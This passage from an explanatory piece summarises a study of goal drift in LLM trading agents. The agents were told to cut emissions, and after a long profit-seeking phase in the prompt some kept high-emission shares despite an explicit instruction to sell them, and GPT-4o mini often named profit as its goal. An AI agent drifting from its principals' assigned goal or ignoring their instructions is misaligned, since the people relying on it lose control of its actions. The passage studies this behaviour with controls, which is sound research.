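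This comes close to outcome devaluation, because the agent repeatedly acts to make a profit and then profit stops being the goal. Arike and colleagues also varied the length of the profit phase, much as other researchers vary the amount of training. However, all the repetition was in the prompt and the weights never changed, so any habit would disappear in a new conversation.

They scored two kinds of drift from the original goal. The first was how much less of its budget the tested agent put into low-emission companies than an agent that had never had the profit goal. If that agent put in 80% and the tested agent put in 60%, the score was 0.2. The second was the excess high-emission shares that the tested agent had failed to sell.

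Drift increased with the length of the profit phase in all four models, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought correctly in all 240 runs and was only slightly slow to sell after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. The models were generally worse at selling old shares than at buying the right new ones. The prompt included an explicit instruction to sell, which makes a misunderstanding of the task a less likely explanation.

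The researchers ran several controls to find the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length, drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier actions with a meaningless sentence, drift rose with the number of times the sentence appeared. This suggests the agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier responses. The models that drifted most in the original experiment also tended to drift most here, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant.

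The researchers also asked each agent what its goal was, in runs where emails and news stories encouraged it to pursue profit. GPT-4o mini gave a goal in line with profit in a large majority of runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. An agent that names profit as its goal and keeps its profitable shares is acting consistently, like the participants who still wanted the devalued reward. But the agents answered after they had finished trading, so they may have inferred the goal from their trades.

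The evidence is mixed when judged by Schulz and Scheuber's table. Persistence grew with the length of the profit phase, as excess habit predicts, but the model that drifted most was also the one most often wrong about its goal. (The table's own test is whether the agent knows which response earns which outcome, rather than whether it knows its goal.) The clearest sign of habit would be an agent that named lower emissions as its goal but kept the high-emission shares anyway. Sorting the individual runs by stated goal would show how often that happened.
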